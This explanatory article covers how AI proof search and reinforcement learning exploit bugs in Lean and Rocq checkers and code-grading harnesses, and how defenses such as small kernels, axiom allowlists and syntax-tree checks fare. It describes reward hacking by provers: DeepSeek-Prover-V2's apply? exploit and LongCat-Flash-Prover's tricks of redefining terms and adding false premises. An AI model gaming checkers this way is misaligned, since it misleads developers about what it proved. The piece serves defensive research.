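# Hardening proof checkers and evaluation harnesses against AI search, and how well each defense has worked

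## Why does a search process find the mistakes in its own checker?

AI systems that write mathematical proofs and computer programs usually generate many candidates, test each one with an automatic checker, and keep those that pass or score best. This is a search process, whether the system samples candidates independently, builds a tree of partial solutions, evolves programs, or trains a model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more frequent. The checker replaces a human referee, who could not read millions of candidates. But the checker is software with its own mistakes, and a search that tries enough candidates will eventually try some whose errors the checker misses. Hardening a checker means changing it, or the system around it, so that fewer of these candidates pass.

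Proof assistants and evaluation harnesses do most of this checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is software in which people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to check them. An evaluation harness is code that runs a submitted program, or sets a task for an AI agent (a model that can issue commands on a computer), then tests the result and reports a score. A false acceptance occurs when either kind of checker marks a candidate as correct though it does not do what the task asked.

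### From candidate to verdict

When a model attempts a competition problem in Lean, someone first translates the problem into a formal statement, and the model writes a proof as text. Much of this text consists of tactics, commands that run code to build part of the proof, for example by doing routine algebra or searching the library for a useful lemma. A large program called the elaborator turns the text into terms of Lean's low-level logical language. Lean's kernel then checks whether the finished term is a valid proof under the rules of the logic. A proof may also rest on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones, propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. The author marks any gap in the proof with the word "sorry", which Lean turns into an extra axiom, sorryAx, so a list of the axioms behind a theorem normally exposes the gap. Finally, a script outside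 the kernel reads Lean's output and counts the problem as solved if it finds no error and no gap.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses that the kernel checks only one step of this chain, that the proof establishes the formal statement. The translation before that step and the bookkeeping after it can both go wrong even when the kernel works correctly. The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for a verdict to be reliable. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, lists what users must trust even under its strictest procedure, including the logic itself, the kernel's implementation of it, the tool that carries the proof to the kernel, the sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) and the statement of the theorem. Looser procedures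 require users to trust more. If a proof has Lean run compiled code instead of having the kernel do the computation, users must also trust the whole compiler.

A harness checks a model's program by running it on a handful of prepared inputs, with no kernel involved. The grader, the part of the harness that computes the score, compares the outputs with the expected ones. For example, HumanEval, a standard set of small Python exercises, includes a task to return only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a wrong solution that also converted decimals to integers. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed a longer test suite that included decimals. The trusted computing base here includes the tests, the expected answers, the grader and the machine they run on. If an agent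 produced the program, it may have been issuing commands on that same machine.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a candidate is right with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability e. If the checker accepts everything that is right, the share of accepted candidates that are false is

e / (p + e).

Suppose a checker accepts one in a million bad candidates (e), and only one candidate in a million is correct (p). About half of what the checker accepts is then false. The chance of at least one false acceptance in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − e)^N, which is about 63% for a million tries and nearly 100% for ten million. More tries increase the number of accepted candidates on a given problem but don't change the share expected to be false, which is why Stroebl and colleagues conclude that resampling against an imperfect checker has a limit that more computing can't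 raise.

So e means little without knowing p. On an easy exercise, where one candidate in ten is right, the same checker accepts about one wrong proof for every 100,000 correct ones. If the statement is false, p is zero and every accepted proof is wrong. For open problems, where people most want a machine's help, p is close to zero.

Over a mixed set of tasks, the share of accepted answers that are false rises with the number of tries. Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 samples per HumanEval task and found that the easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, which left the later attempts to tasks with a low p. When they set the penalty for a false acceptance at four times the value of a correct answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with computing costs ignored. They treated proof checkers as an exception, an "oracle" without false acceptances. That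 view was common in 2024, but it describes an ideal kernel more accurately than the pipelines around real kernels.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured the share of accepted proofs that were invalid in such a pipeline. They ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, on the 659 university competition problems of PutnamBench. Their checker accepted any proof that compiled without a visible "sorry". Afterwards they listed the axioms behind every accepted proof and threw out the proofs that relied on sorryAx.

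| Search method | Attempts per problem | Problems "solved" | Left after the audit | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Under independent sampling, four times as many attempts produced one more genuine solution and four more fakes. These are counts of problems from single runs, so they only approximate the formula, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the larger numbers to tree search. The same audit found no fakes from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. The value of e therefore depends on both the generator and the checker, since a hole in the checker does no harm until some model tends to produce candidates that fit it.

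### Why learning from the verdict makes it worse

Blind sampling leaves e fixed for the whole run. Reinforcement learning does not, because it changes the model that generates the candidates. In the usual set-up the checker pays a reward of 1 for an accepted candidate and 0 for any other. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training rule, then scores each candidate against the others for the same problem. In the form that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give, and leaving out a small constant, the score is

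A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If the checker accepts one candidate out of 32, that candidate gets a score of about +5.6 and each of the others about −0.18. The model then shifts strongly towards whatever the accepted candidate did, whether or not the checker was right to accept it. A trick that exploits the checker may also be easier to reuse on other theorems than a correct proof, which has to suit its own theorem.

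The model in the table acquired its habit in this way. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), which introduced the Chinese company DeepSeek's model, describes a training loop with 256 problems per iteration and 32 candidates for each, or a million candidates in about 122 iterations. The paper reports that the small model unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the far larger version could not, often using an unusual pair of lemmas about cardinal numbers, and classes this as "skill discovery". Days later, Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, traced at least three of the published proofs, two of them for PutnamBench, to a bug in Lean's front end. A library-search tactic left a gap in the proof, a jump between type levels suppressed the warning about the gap, and Lean never passed the proof to its kernel. The cardinal-number lemmas were a way to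 make the jump. Rute did not know whether anyone had noticed the bug before the model triggered it. *LeanTree* (2025) also attributes the small model's unexpected results to this bug.

Controlled experiments are needed to see e grow step by step. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimals and planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the true one, the share of wrong answers that passed rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Learning then stalled, because almost every candidate in a group earned the same reward and the scores in the formula above shrank towards zero. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with the faultless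 checker. When the word was "Certainly", final accuracy was higher, at 64.3%, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. Training could collapse even when the error rate was low at the start.

Evolutionary search can find a checker's mistakes without training a model. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates, alters them and scores them again, as Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve does. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran a small version against a deliberately faulty arithmetic checker that took the first number in a response as the answer. The search ended with an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter checker rated only 0.154 of its answers correct. When the search ran against the stricter checker, both figures were 0.762. The search had access only to the rewards, not to the checker's source code. In a separate test with a fixed pool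 of answer templates, four queries were enough to find a flaw in all 100 trials. The mechanism is the same with real checkers, but these were toy checkers with planted bugs, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly a search would find real flaws.

Training does not always enlarge the pool of wrong but accepted outputs. Checker errors that occur at random, regardless of what the candidate contains, mostly slow learning, because they give the model no pattern to learn. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, also describe training on Python exercises with leaky unit tests, where the pool of wrong but accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. This makes it hard to certify a checker in advance by measuring its error rate on a fixed sample.

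### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference calls a proof attempt "honest" if its goal is a valid proof. An honest attempt may contain mistakes, and so may the tactics it calls, but it contains no code that plainly serves only to get around the system. The manual calls code "malicious" if it goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in this class.

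A search process can find a checker's mistakes whether or not the AI wants to exploit them. A mathematician's honest mistakes are unlikely to coincide with bugs in Lean's own code, so ordinary checks catch nearly all of them. A search process discards the candidates that the checker rejects, so the only wrong proofs it keeps are those that trigger a bug. The results can look like the work of someone who studied the checker for weaknesses, even if each candidate began as a random variation. A commenter in Rute's forum thread pointed out that a trained prover treats an accepted exploit as a correct proof.

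Developers have begun to plan for this. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, added a "legality" check to its Lean prover's training to catch proofs that altered the theorem, changed the context in which Lean compiled it, or introduced the model's own axioms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. The two clean provers in Vamshi and Yang's audit suggest that "any" is too strong, but it is a sensible assumption when designing a checker. In December 2025 Rute still judged deceptive-looking AI proofs to be rare, but warned that they could range from inconsistent variables slipped in before a theorem to a true soundness bug, which lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 in The Lean Language Reference record fixes for several soundness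 bugs in the kernel, so e is not zero even there.

Each of the main defenses works on a different part of the trusted computing base. For proofs, designers keep the kernel small, restrict the axioms and tactics that a proof may use, and isolate the checker from submitted code. They also re-check proofs with independently written kernels, which matters for cases like the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and they need a way to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. For programs and agents, they draw test inputs at random or hide them, move the grader out of the agent's reach, and monitor transcripts of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs. How well a defense works depends on how many false acceptances it stops and how much correct work it rejects.

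Besides counting the wrong answers a checker accepts, a test should count the correct answers it rejects, because a checker that rejects everything would score perfectly on the first measure. Ray compared two existing open-source answer checkers on 100 arithmetic responses. The looser one accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none, but the stricter one could read only 76 of the responses, while the looser one could read 90. Neither rejected a correct answer in that small test. At scale, checkers can reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of about 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct.

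## What does a small trusted kernel protect against?

The kernel is the oldest of these defenses, and it was designed to guard against human mistakes and faulty software, not a search process. Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician, began work around 1966 on Automath, one of the first systems for checking mathematics by computer. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, he later compared a program that finds proofs to a professor and a program that checks them to a student. The professor's work is harder, but the professor can choose the topics, while the student must accept all correct mathematics and reject everything else. Such a checker needs no ingenuity, so it can be short enough for people to read closely and trust.

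### The de Bruijn criterion and the LCF design

Automath keeps checking simple by treating proofs like any other mathematical object. Every object has a type, such as "natural number" for 3. A proof's type corresponds to the statement it proves. To apply a theorem that begins "let x be a real number with p(x) > 3", the user supplies a number and a proof that it meets the condition. The machine then compares their types with those the theorem requires. In the early 1970s L.S. van Benthem Jutting used Automath to check a complete textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, and had problems with memory but never with speed.

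The general principle is named after de Bruijn. As Barendregt and Wiedijk define it in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, a proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small program can check its proofs independently. A formal proof may fill several megabytes, but it uses only a few logical rules, so its checker can be small enough for a logician to inspect. Anyone who doubts the result can run a different checker on the same proof. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, adds that a tool for checking other tools must itself be checked, and that this regress stops only if the last tool has "a basic simplicity". Because the hardware, operating system or compiler could still fail, de Bruijn saw no way to an absolute guarantee, only a large improvement on people doing the same mechanical work.

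Robin Milner arrived at a different design because of a shortage of memory. His first proof assistant, Stanford LCF, stored whole proofs, and by 1972 they were filling the memory of a computer with little more than one megabyte. Its successor, Edinburgh LCF, discarded each step of a proof after carrying it out and kept only the theorem. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that this was safe because theorems belong to a protected data type, called thm, and the only operations that produce a value of this type are the axioms and inference rules of the logic. For example, one rule might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". No operation turns an arbitrary formula into a theorem. A tactic can run any computation, but it has to call these operations to produce a theorem, because the programming language's type checker blocks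 any other route. The preface to the 1979 book on Edinburgh LCF, which Paulson quotes in lecture slides, states the guarantee as "all values of type thm must be theorems".

The widely used proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light follow Milner's LCF design, while Lean and Rocq store proofs, as de Bruijn's system did. The LCF design saves a great deal of space, but the kernel produces no certificate for an outsider to check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel itself. De Bruijn disliked "black box systems" that find a proof and then discard it. Paulson, a creator of Isabelle, replies that Rocq's users also use tricks to keep their stored proofs small, and that mathematicians should want a third safeguard, a human-readable proof script.

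The criterion's name has since taken on a looser meaning. Rocq's reference manual uses it for the separation between a small trusted kernel and the much larger program around it. This requirement is weaker than Barendregt and Wiedijk's, because a kernel can be small and separate in the source code but still share memory with everything it is supposed to check.

### From tactic script to verdict

A very short Lean theorem is enough to show the kernel's part in the work.

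```
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The opening line states that, for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" yields "q and p". The tactic "constructor" splits the goal into its two halves, q and p. The remaining lines supply them from the second and first halves of h. The elaborator runs these commands and assembles a proof term:

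```
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The kernel receives only this term, not the tactics. Since h has the type p ∧ q, the kernel infers that "And.right h" has the type q and "And.left h" has the type p. "And.intro" combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B, so the whole term proves q ∧ p under the stated assumption. This matches the declared theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof and the system adds the theorem to the environment, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a map from names to declarations. Later proofs can then use the theorem by name.

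If a bug in a tactic put the two halves in the wrong order, the term would prove p ∧ q, the types would not match, and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks terms the same way regardless of their source, so it would also reject a language model's bad guess or a term that cites a lemma missing from the environment. Rocq's manual therefore says that users can rely on complicated tactics from outside plugins without having to trust them. The kernel is a very effective filter for a search process, since nearly all wrong candidates contain some step that does not follow. It also rejects few correct proofs. A sound proof may fail because the check runs out of time or memory, but not because its form is unusual, which is a problem for checkers of informal arithmetic.

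### Errors that never reach the kernel

The kernel establishes only that a term has a certain type, given the environment, and it can check only the terms that the rest of the system passes to it. Invalid proofs from DeepSeek's small prover were accepted because the kernel never received them.

Parsing is another weak point. A person reads the theorem as text, but the kernel checks what the elaborator produced from it. If a file gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, the kernel may correctly accept a trivial statement that looks like a famous conjecture. In 2022 Paulson imagined a contractor hiding the gaps in a verified operating system by tampering with the way formulas are read and displayed. Paulson wrote that engineering a proof assistant against such a threat "smacks of paranoia". That was a fair judgement of the people who used proof assistants then, but it is less reassuring when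 the user is a search process, which can find the same trick without anyone intending to deceive.

The environment can also be wrong. Most Lean projects import thousands of theorems from compiled files, and Lean normally loads them without having the kernel check their proofs again. If someone puts a false theorem into the environment, either by altering such a file or by inserting the theorem directly with code, a correct kernel will still accept later proofs that rely on it. Rocq has had a related fault, in which it did not properly check data it read from its own compiled files.

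Lean's tactics usually run in the same process as the kernel and so share its memory. *Verifying leangoppa* (Bernstein, 2023), on a set of Lean proofs about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project can spoil the verification or destroy the user's files. Bernstein concluded that the proofs depend on a large trusted computing base, no matter how small the kernel is. Similarly, an LCF-style kernel's protection fails if other code can bypass the programming language's type system and create a theorem directly.

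In July 2026, with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a bug that belongs to this group even though the faulty code was in the kernel. A malicious program running in the kernel's process could make it accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, which contains the fix, argue that the bug gave attackers nothing new, since such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The argument is sound, but it also implies that a kernel can guarantee little when malicious code runs in its process. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from possibly dishonest sources.

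A proof assistant can also report an absurd result even when its kernel is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual check marks beside a tiny proof of the theorem, which took Andrew Wiles years to prove. The cause was a bug in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. The security firm's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method, and they stress that it is not a soundness bug in the kernel. It affected every stable version of Lean 4 through 4.33.1.

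### Soundness bugs on record

Kernels have bugs too, and the published record is uneven. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), there are no known reports of a kernel soundness bug in any release of Lean 3, the version before the current one. Carneiro had also proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinity, is consistent. That proof covers the rules of the logic, but not whether the program follows them. When developers rewrote most of Lean for version 4, they kept the old kernel but added features to it, mainly for speed, and these changes introduced soundness bugs. Lean 3's clean record is good evidence that ordinary users did not run into bugs by accident, but weaker evidence about what a determined search would have found, because nobody had today's models to search with.

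The developers of Rocq, formerly Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs going back to version 8.0. The copy that shipped with version 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones and one more that is probably harmless. The largest group, 19 of the fixed bugs, concerns the "conversion machines", the code that evaluates terms to decide whether two are equal. In one case, two constructors (the basic forms a value can take) collided in types with more than 256 constructors. In another, a faulty translation of names into OCaml led the system to treat True and False as the same. Other entries involve modules, or the "universe" levels that stop a type from containing itself.

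Many entries include a risk estimate, which mostly measures the danger of triggering the bug by accident. One bug was rated "unprobable by chance". Another needed plugin code that an honest developer would be unlikely to write. One of the unfixed bugs would probably just crash the program "outside a deliberate attack". These ratings are sensible for human users but offer little reassurance about an AI search process.

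The length of the list is a poor measure of Rocq's quality compared with other systems, because it partly reflects careful record-keeping. In *Coq trusted kernel code size*, a discussion on the system's forum, a developer says that serious changes to the kernel's theory traditionally need a peer-reviewed paper and that several people regularly scrutinise the code. The developer also calls the theory of modules "fuzzy" and one feature of the universe system "outright broken". Such a detailed public list helps attackers as well as users, because it shows where earlier mistakes have clustered.

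In March 2026 Tristan Stérin tested several kernels more directly by having Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, look for soundness bugs in them with hints from experts. The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel but some in unofficial Lean kernels.

The counts depend on the experts' hints as well as on the kernels, so they don't rank the kernels. An expert who knows where a kernel is fragile can save the model most of the search, and a hint about a feature such as Rocq's universe levels is of no use against a kernel without it. Each proof of False is solid evidence against the kernel that accepted it, since anyone can rerun the proof. The zero for Lean is much weaker evidence that its kernel is sound, and by the end of July Lean's developers had fixed two soundness bugs in the official kernel: Hulin's, and bug #14576, which allowed the false disproof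 of the Collatz conjecture.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703 rocq* (2026), a security notice from August, describes a further bug, in the part of Rocq's kernel that checks whether recursive functions terminate. Without this check, a function that calls itself forever could define a number n equal to n + 1, which implies that 0 = 1. Rocq's checker looks for an argument that gets smaller with each call. For certain groups of functions that call one another, it examined only each function's calls to itself, so it missed arguments that grew in calls between functions. The resulting proof of False needed no axiom, plugin or unsafe setting, and Rocq's own report of the proof's assumptions showed no problem. The bug was introduced in version 8.20 and lasted until 9.2.0.

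### How much belongs in the kernel?

The faulty code in the Collatz episode handled nested inductive types. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on Machine Logic, Paulson argues that such code does not belong in a kernel at all. An inductive type, such as lists or trees, is a set of objects built up from basic forms. It is nested if its definition places the type inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of further trees. According to ammkrn's *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, Lean's kernel temporarily translates these definitions into a group of types that refer to one another. It also gives each type a principle for defining functions and proving theorems about it. If the translation is wrong, the kernel can end up with a false principle, and no further check will catch the error.

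Isabelle obtains the same types without extending its kernel. A program outside the kernel constructs each new type from notions already in the logic, then proves the principles that users need. In an earlier paper, Paulson traces the approach to a package that Milner wrote for Edinburgh LCF. In *Inductive datatypes in HOL*, Berghofer and Wenzel extended it in Isabelle to nested types and types that refer to one another, still by definition and proof. A mistake in such a package normally makes a proof fail, which is annoying for users but does not make the logic unsound.

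The difference shows in the size of kernels and in the decisions that they have to make:

| Kernel | Size of the trusted code | Inductive types and recursion | Evaluation of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | About 500 lines in one file | Constructed outside the kernel | Little more than putting an argument into a function |
| Lean 4 | A directory of C++ files | Built in, including nested types | Full evaluation, with special code for large whole numbers |
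| Rocq | Parts of three source folders | Built in, with a termination checker | Full evaluation, with two fast evaluators and machine arithmetic |

Line counts are hard to compare across programming languages, so the right-hand columns are a better guide to risk. Each feature listed there is another thing the kernel must check. Termination checking is one example. Jenkins and colleagues, in work on inductive definitions, argue that putting it in the core of a prover conflicts with the de Bruijn criterion. Simple termination checks reject many harmless functions, so developers keep making the checks more sophisticated so that they accept more. The 2026 Rocq bug was in this kind of analysis.

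The main reasons to make a kernel larger are speed and storage. De Bruijn gives the example of a proof that uses the product of 239 and 4,649, which is 1,111,111. In the simplest formal notation, which writes each number as so many successors of zero, the answer alone takes more than a million symbols. Users can define decimal or binary numerals and prove that the usual calculation methods work for them, but then each small step of a calculation needs its own justification. If the kernel has fast arithmetic built in, the product takes a single operation, but the arithmetic code becomes part of the trusted computing base.

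Large computations make the pressure much greater. Barendregt and Wiedijk point to the four colour theorem, whose proof checks 633 configurations and involves millions of cases. A system can record a justification for every step, or it can follow what they call the Poincaré Principle and accept certain equations without a proof because an algorithm can verify them. They concede that the second option puts "somewhat of a strain" on the de Bruijn criterion, but defend it by arguing that the basic steps of computation are simple. That defence fits a plain evaluator better than the highly optimised ones in Rocq, where many of the recorded bugs occurred.

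Keeping features out of the kernel also has a bigger downside in systems that store proofs. Isabelle can derive many facts about a new type, then discard the steps and keep only the theorems. Lean and Rocq would have to keep the derivations in their proof terms. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) studies how adding symbols and rules to a kernel shortens proofs. Many users of Lean and Rocq also want to run the functions they reason about, and built-in recursion makes this easier than a construction from sets does.

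Some of these features are riskier than others. Carneiro regards most of Lean 4's additions as abbreviations for things the older logic could already express. Two exceptions are nested inductive types and a rule that equates any record with the one rebuilt from its fields, which change the theory enough that the earlier soundness proof no longer applies directly. Paulson's objection is therefore strongest against nested types and weaker against fast arithmetic, where the correct answer is never in dispute. Paulson admits that even a much smaller kernel would not guarantee soundness, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and another could turn up at any time.

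## Do limits on axioms and tactics stop fake proofs?

A correct kernel accepts whatever follows from the axioms and theorems in its environment, so one false axiom is enough to prove anything. Graders therefore limit which axioms and theorems a proof may assume and which commands may build it. Limits on axioms work very well against unfinished proofs and invented assumptions, as long as the grader reads Lean's output correctly, but they cannot detect a proof of the wrong statement. Limits on the source code can catch some of these proofs, though they are easier to get around and also reject some legitimate ones.

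### How Lean lists a proof's axioms

The command "#print axioms", followed by a theorem's name, lists the axioms that theorem depends on. Lean starts from the finished proof term and recursively looks up every definition and theorem used in the term, recording each axiom it reaches. The flip_and theorem in the previous section depends on no axioms. In the following example, a helper theorem has a gap.

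```
theorem helper (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  sorry

theorem result (a b c : Nat) : (a + b) + c = (b + a) + c := by
  rw [helper a b]

#print axioms result
```

The proof of "result" has no gap of its own, and Lean's editor puts the usual check marks beside it. But it relies on the incomplete helper, so the command prints "'result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]". The Lean Language Reference recommends listing the axioms as the next step because the check marks appear even when an earlier theorem is incomplete.

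A finished Lean proof in ordinary mathematics may depend on three standard axioms. Propext makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Quot.sound makes objects equal once a definition has grouped them together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Classical.choice supplies an element of any non-empty type without specifying which one, and Lean uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false. These three are enough for Mathlib, the large library that most Lean projects build on, so a legitimate proof rarely needs a fourth.

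A theorem that relies on a nonstandard axiom holds only if that axiom does, and the axiom may be absurd. In a forum thread about *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Rute recalled that during work on an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, the team had run into an axiom of False that they had not thought to check for. Newer benchmarks guard against this by listing the permitted axioms, which is safer than listing forbidden ones because it also excludes bad axioms that nobody anticipated. *FormalQualBench*, a set of theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, lists the three standard axioms in its configuration file. *AutoformBench* (2026), which covers advanced mathematics, sets the permitted axioms in each problem's configuration.

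### The apply? fault

DeepSeek's small prover got its invalid proofs accepted because its developers relied on Lean's messages and did not check what Lean had proved. The proofs used "apply?", a tactic meant for people partway through a proof. It searches the library for useful lemmas and prints suggestions. If none of them completes the goal, it fills the goal with a temporary placeholder, so that the user does not see an error about a goal they are still working on. Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, gave no warning.

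When Lean reports an error in a proof, it marks the place with a special kind of gap. It then hides later errors that involve the gap, since they are usually consequences of the first. The apply? tactic created this kind of gap without reporting anything. The model's proofs also contained a real error, a jump between type levels, which Lean hid because of the gap. Lean still stopped before adding the theorem to the environment, but the user saw no error or warning.

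Most of the usual checks did not detect the flaw. The editor showed no problems, and the project built successfully even with warnings treated as errors. lean4checker, which rechecks stored proofs with the kernel, found nothing wrong because Lean had not stored the proof. A Lean user re-ran all of DeepSeek's proofs for miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, on the same version of Lean and at first reported no issues. The first clue came from a reader, Wang Jingting, who noticed that the two sample proofs in DeepSeek's appendix proved almost nothing before calling apply?. The Kimina Lean Server, a tool for checking many proofs in parallel, then classed one of these samples as incomplete.

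Besides the two PutnamBench solutions, Rute listed one affected proof for miniF2F. Rute at first thought that listing the axioms would have shown nothing suspicious, but later concluded that it would have caught the proofs unintentionally, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. A script that searched the output for "sorryAx" and accepted everything else would still have passed all three proofs. A grader has to check that a theorem with the expected name exists and that its list of axioms is acceptable.

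One existing tool, an autograder Rob Lewis had written for students' Lean homework, did this. Lewis and Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, tried it on a minimal version of the fault. It reported that the submission did not contain the theorem on Lean 4.9.0, and that the proof contained "sorry" on 4.15.0.

The versions differ because Lean 4.13.0 moved the check on type levels to a later stage. After that change, Lean added the theorem to the environment and issued its warning. This blocked the method DeepSeek's model had used, months before anyone described it. But in May 2025 Zhu found a variant that worked in the then-current release. Lean's developers fixed the flaw two days later, for version 4.20.0.

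Morrison called the fault a user-interface bug, since nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else, and argued that any automatic grader should confirm that the theorem exists. Rute replied that Lean needed a robust, easy-to-use grader because people would otherwise be lazy. Morrison described the fault accurately, but Rute's point was more useful to AI developers, who had followed normal practice and still published false results. Comparator, released later, includes an axiom check.

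The fake PutnamBench solutions that Vamshi and Yang found in August 2026 came from the same model. Their first scan looked for the word `sorry`, which a proof using `apply?` need not contain. For the audit, they added `#print axioms` to every accepted proof across four benchmarks and recompiled it. They also searched for `apply?` and the telltale cardinal-number lemmas, but only to flag suspicious proofs. They then deleted the suspicious step from each flagged proof and confirmed that it no longer compiled.

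The audit found no accepted proof that depended on sorryAx on the other three benchmarks, two of which cover physics. On one of the physics sets, the DeepSeek model tried the trick on only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model knew too little about the physics definitions to build the context that the trick requires. Their count may be too low, because they classed a proof as fake only if it depended on sorryAx, and so would have missed one that changed the meaning of the statement instead.

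The tactics' progress display can also mislead a grader. *Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025) described a model in training whose score on miniF2F jumped to 99.83%. All its proofs used the same bug, which made Lean show "No Goals". That message means the tactics have nothing left to do, not that the kernel has accepted the proof.

### Searching the source for forbidden code

Some graders inspect the submitted text as well, and the simplest way is to ban certain words. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, described a test on 297 unsolved conjectures that Google DeepMind had collected in Lean. The grader rejected any submission containing one of 19 banned words, such as "sorry", "admit" and "native_decide". It also treated warnings as errors and checked the axioms. Other Lean users pointed out that a file could pass all this and still not prove the theorem, and Hatfield agreed that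 the design did not cover redefined terms or altered statements. (The one proof it had accepted, by Gemini 3 Flash, was of a known and easy bound that the collection had wrongly labelled as open.)

Word bans fail because a Lean file can contain code that builds new commands and runs them. For example, the code could assemble the word "axiom" from pieces, and a search for the whole word would find nothing. A longer list of banned words would not help, since there are endless ways to split a word. But a proof can use an axiom only if the axiom exists in the environment when Lean finishes the proof, so checking the finished proof's dependencies finds it, however the command was written.

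Banning words also rejects legitimate submissions. A comment explaining how the author removed the last "sorry" contains the forbidden word, and the name of a harmless lemma might too. Graders can avoid some of these mistakes by parsing the file into a syntax tree, which records whether each piece of text is a comment or a theorem's name, statement, or proof. A program can then compare the submitted theorem with the original and look for particular kinds of command.

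A syntax tree still represents the source text rather than the result of Lean's elaboration. Lean also lets a file introduce new notation and commands, which a separate parser written for the grader cannot interpret. The grader therefore has to forbid them or risk misreading the rest of the file. Because human authors often use custom notation, such a ban is more acceptable for competition problems than for research mathematics.

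### How LongCat-Flash-Prover's reward went wrong

One of the users who replied to Hatfield knew of no model that had cheated through such tricks, but expected models to do so once developers trained them on direct feedback from Lean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* documents a case. During the model's reinforcement learning, a proof earned its reward if Lean compiled the file and the definition of the target theorem matched the original. The model could edit everything else in the file, because a real proof may need extra imports, definitions and helper lemmas. Around step 80, the pass rate on the training problems jumped, and the developers found that the model was using this freedom to cheat.

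They sorted the tricks into nine kinds. Some avoided proving the theorem by making Lean stop reading the file before reaching it, declaring an unproved assumption, switching off a safety check to allow circular reasoning, or changing how Lean processed commands. The others changed the problem by proving a trivial theorem under the same name, adding a contradictory premise, or giving a new meaning to something in the statement.

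The developers illustrate the last of these with a 2025 Putnam problem about a set of positive integers. Whenever a number n is in the set, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The task is to prove that the set contains all positive integers. If the file first redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other, the conclusion follows at once, even though the text of the theorem is unchanged. The proof needs no suspicious axiom, so a list of its axioms would look normal.

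The developers responded by writing a small parser that turns both the original problem and the submission into syntax trees. The new check compares the trees strictly and looks for the nine kinds of trick throughout the file, not only in the target theorem. They added it to the reward, went back to step 80 and resumed training from there. They then had a version of the model from the original run and one from the repaired run write proofs for 1,024 training problems, and applied the checks one after another:

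| Checks passed | Hacking model (step 100) | Repaired model (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
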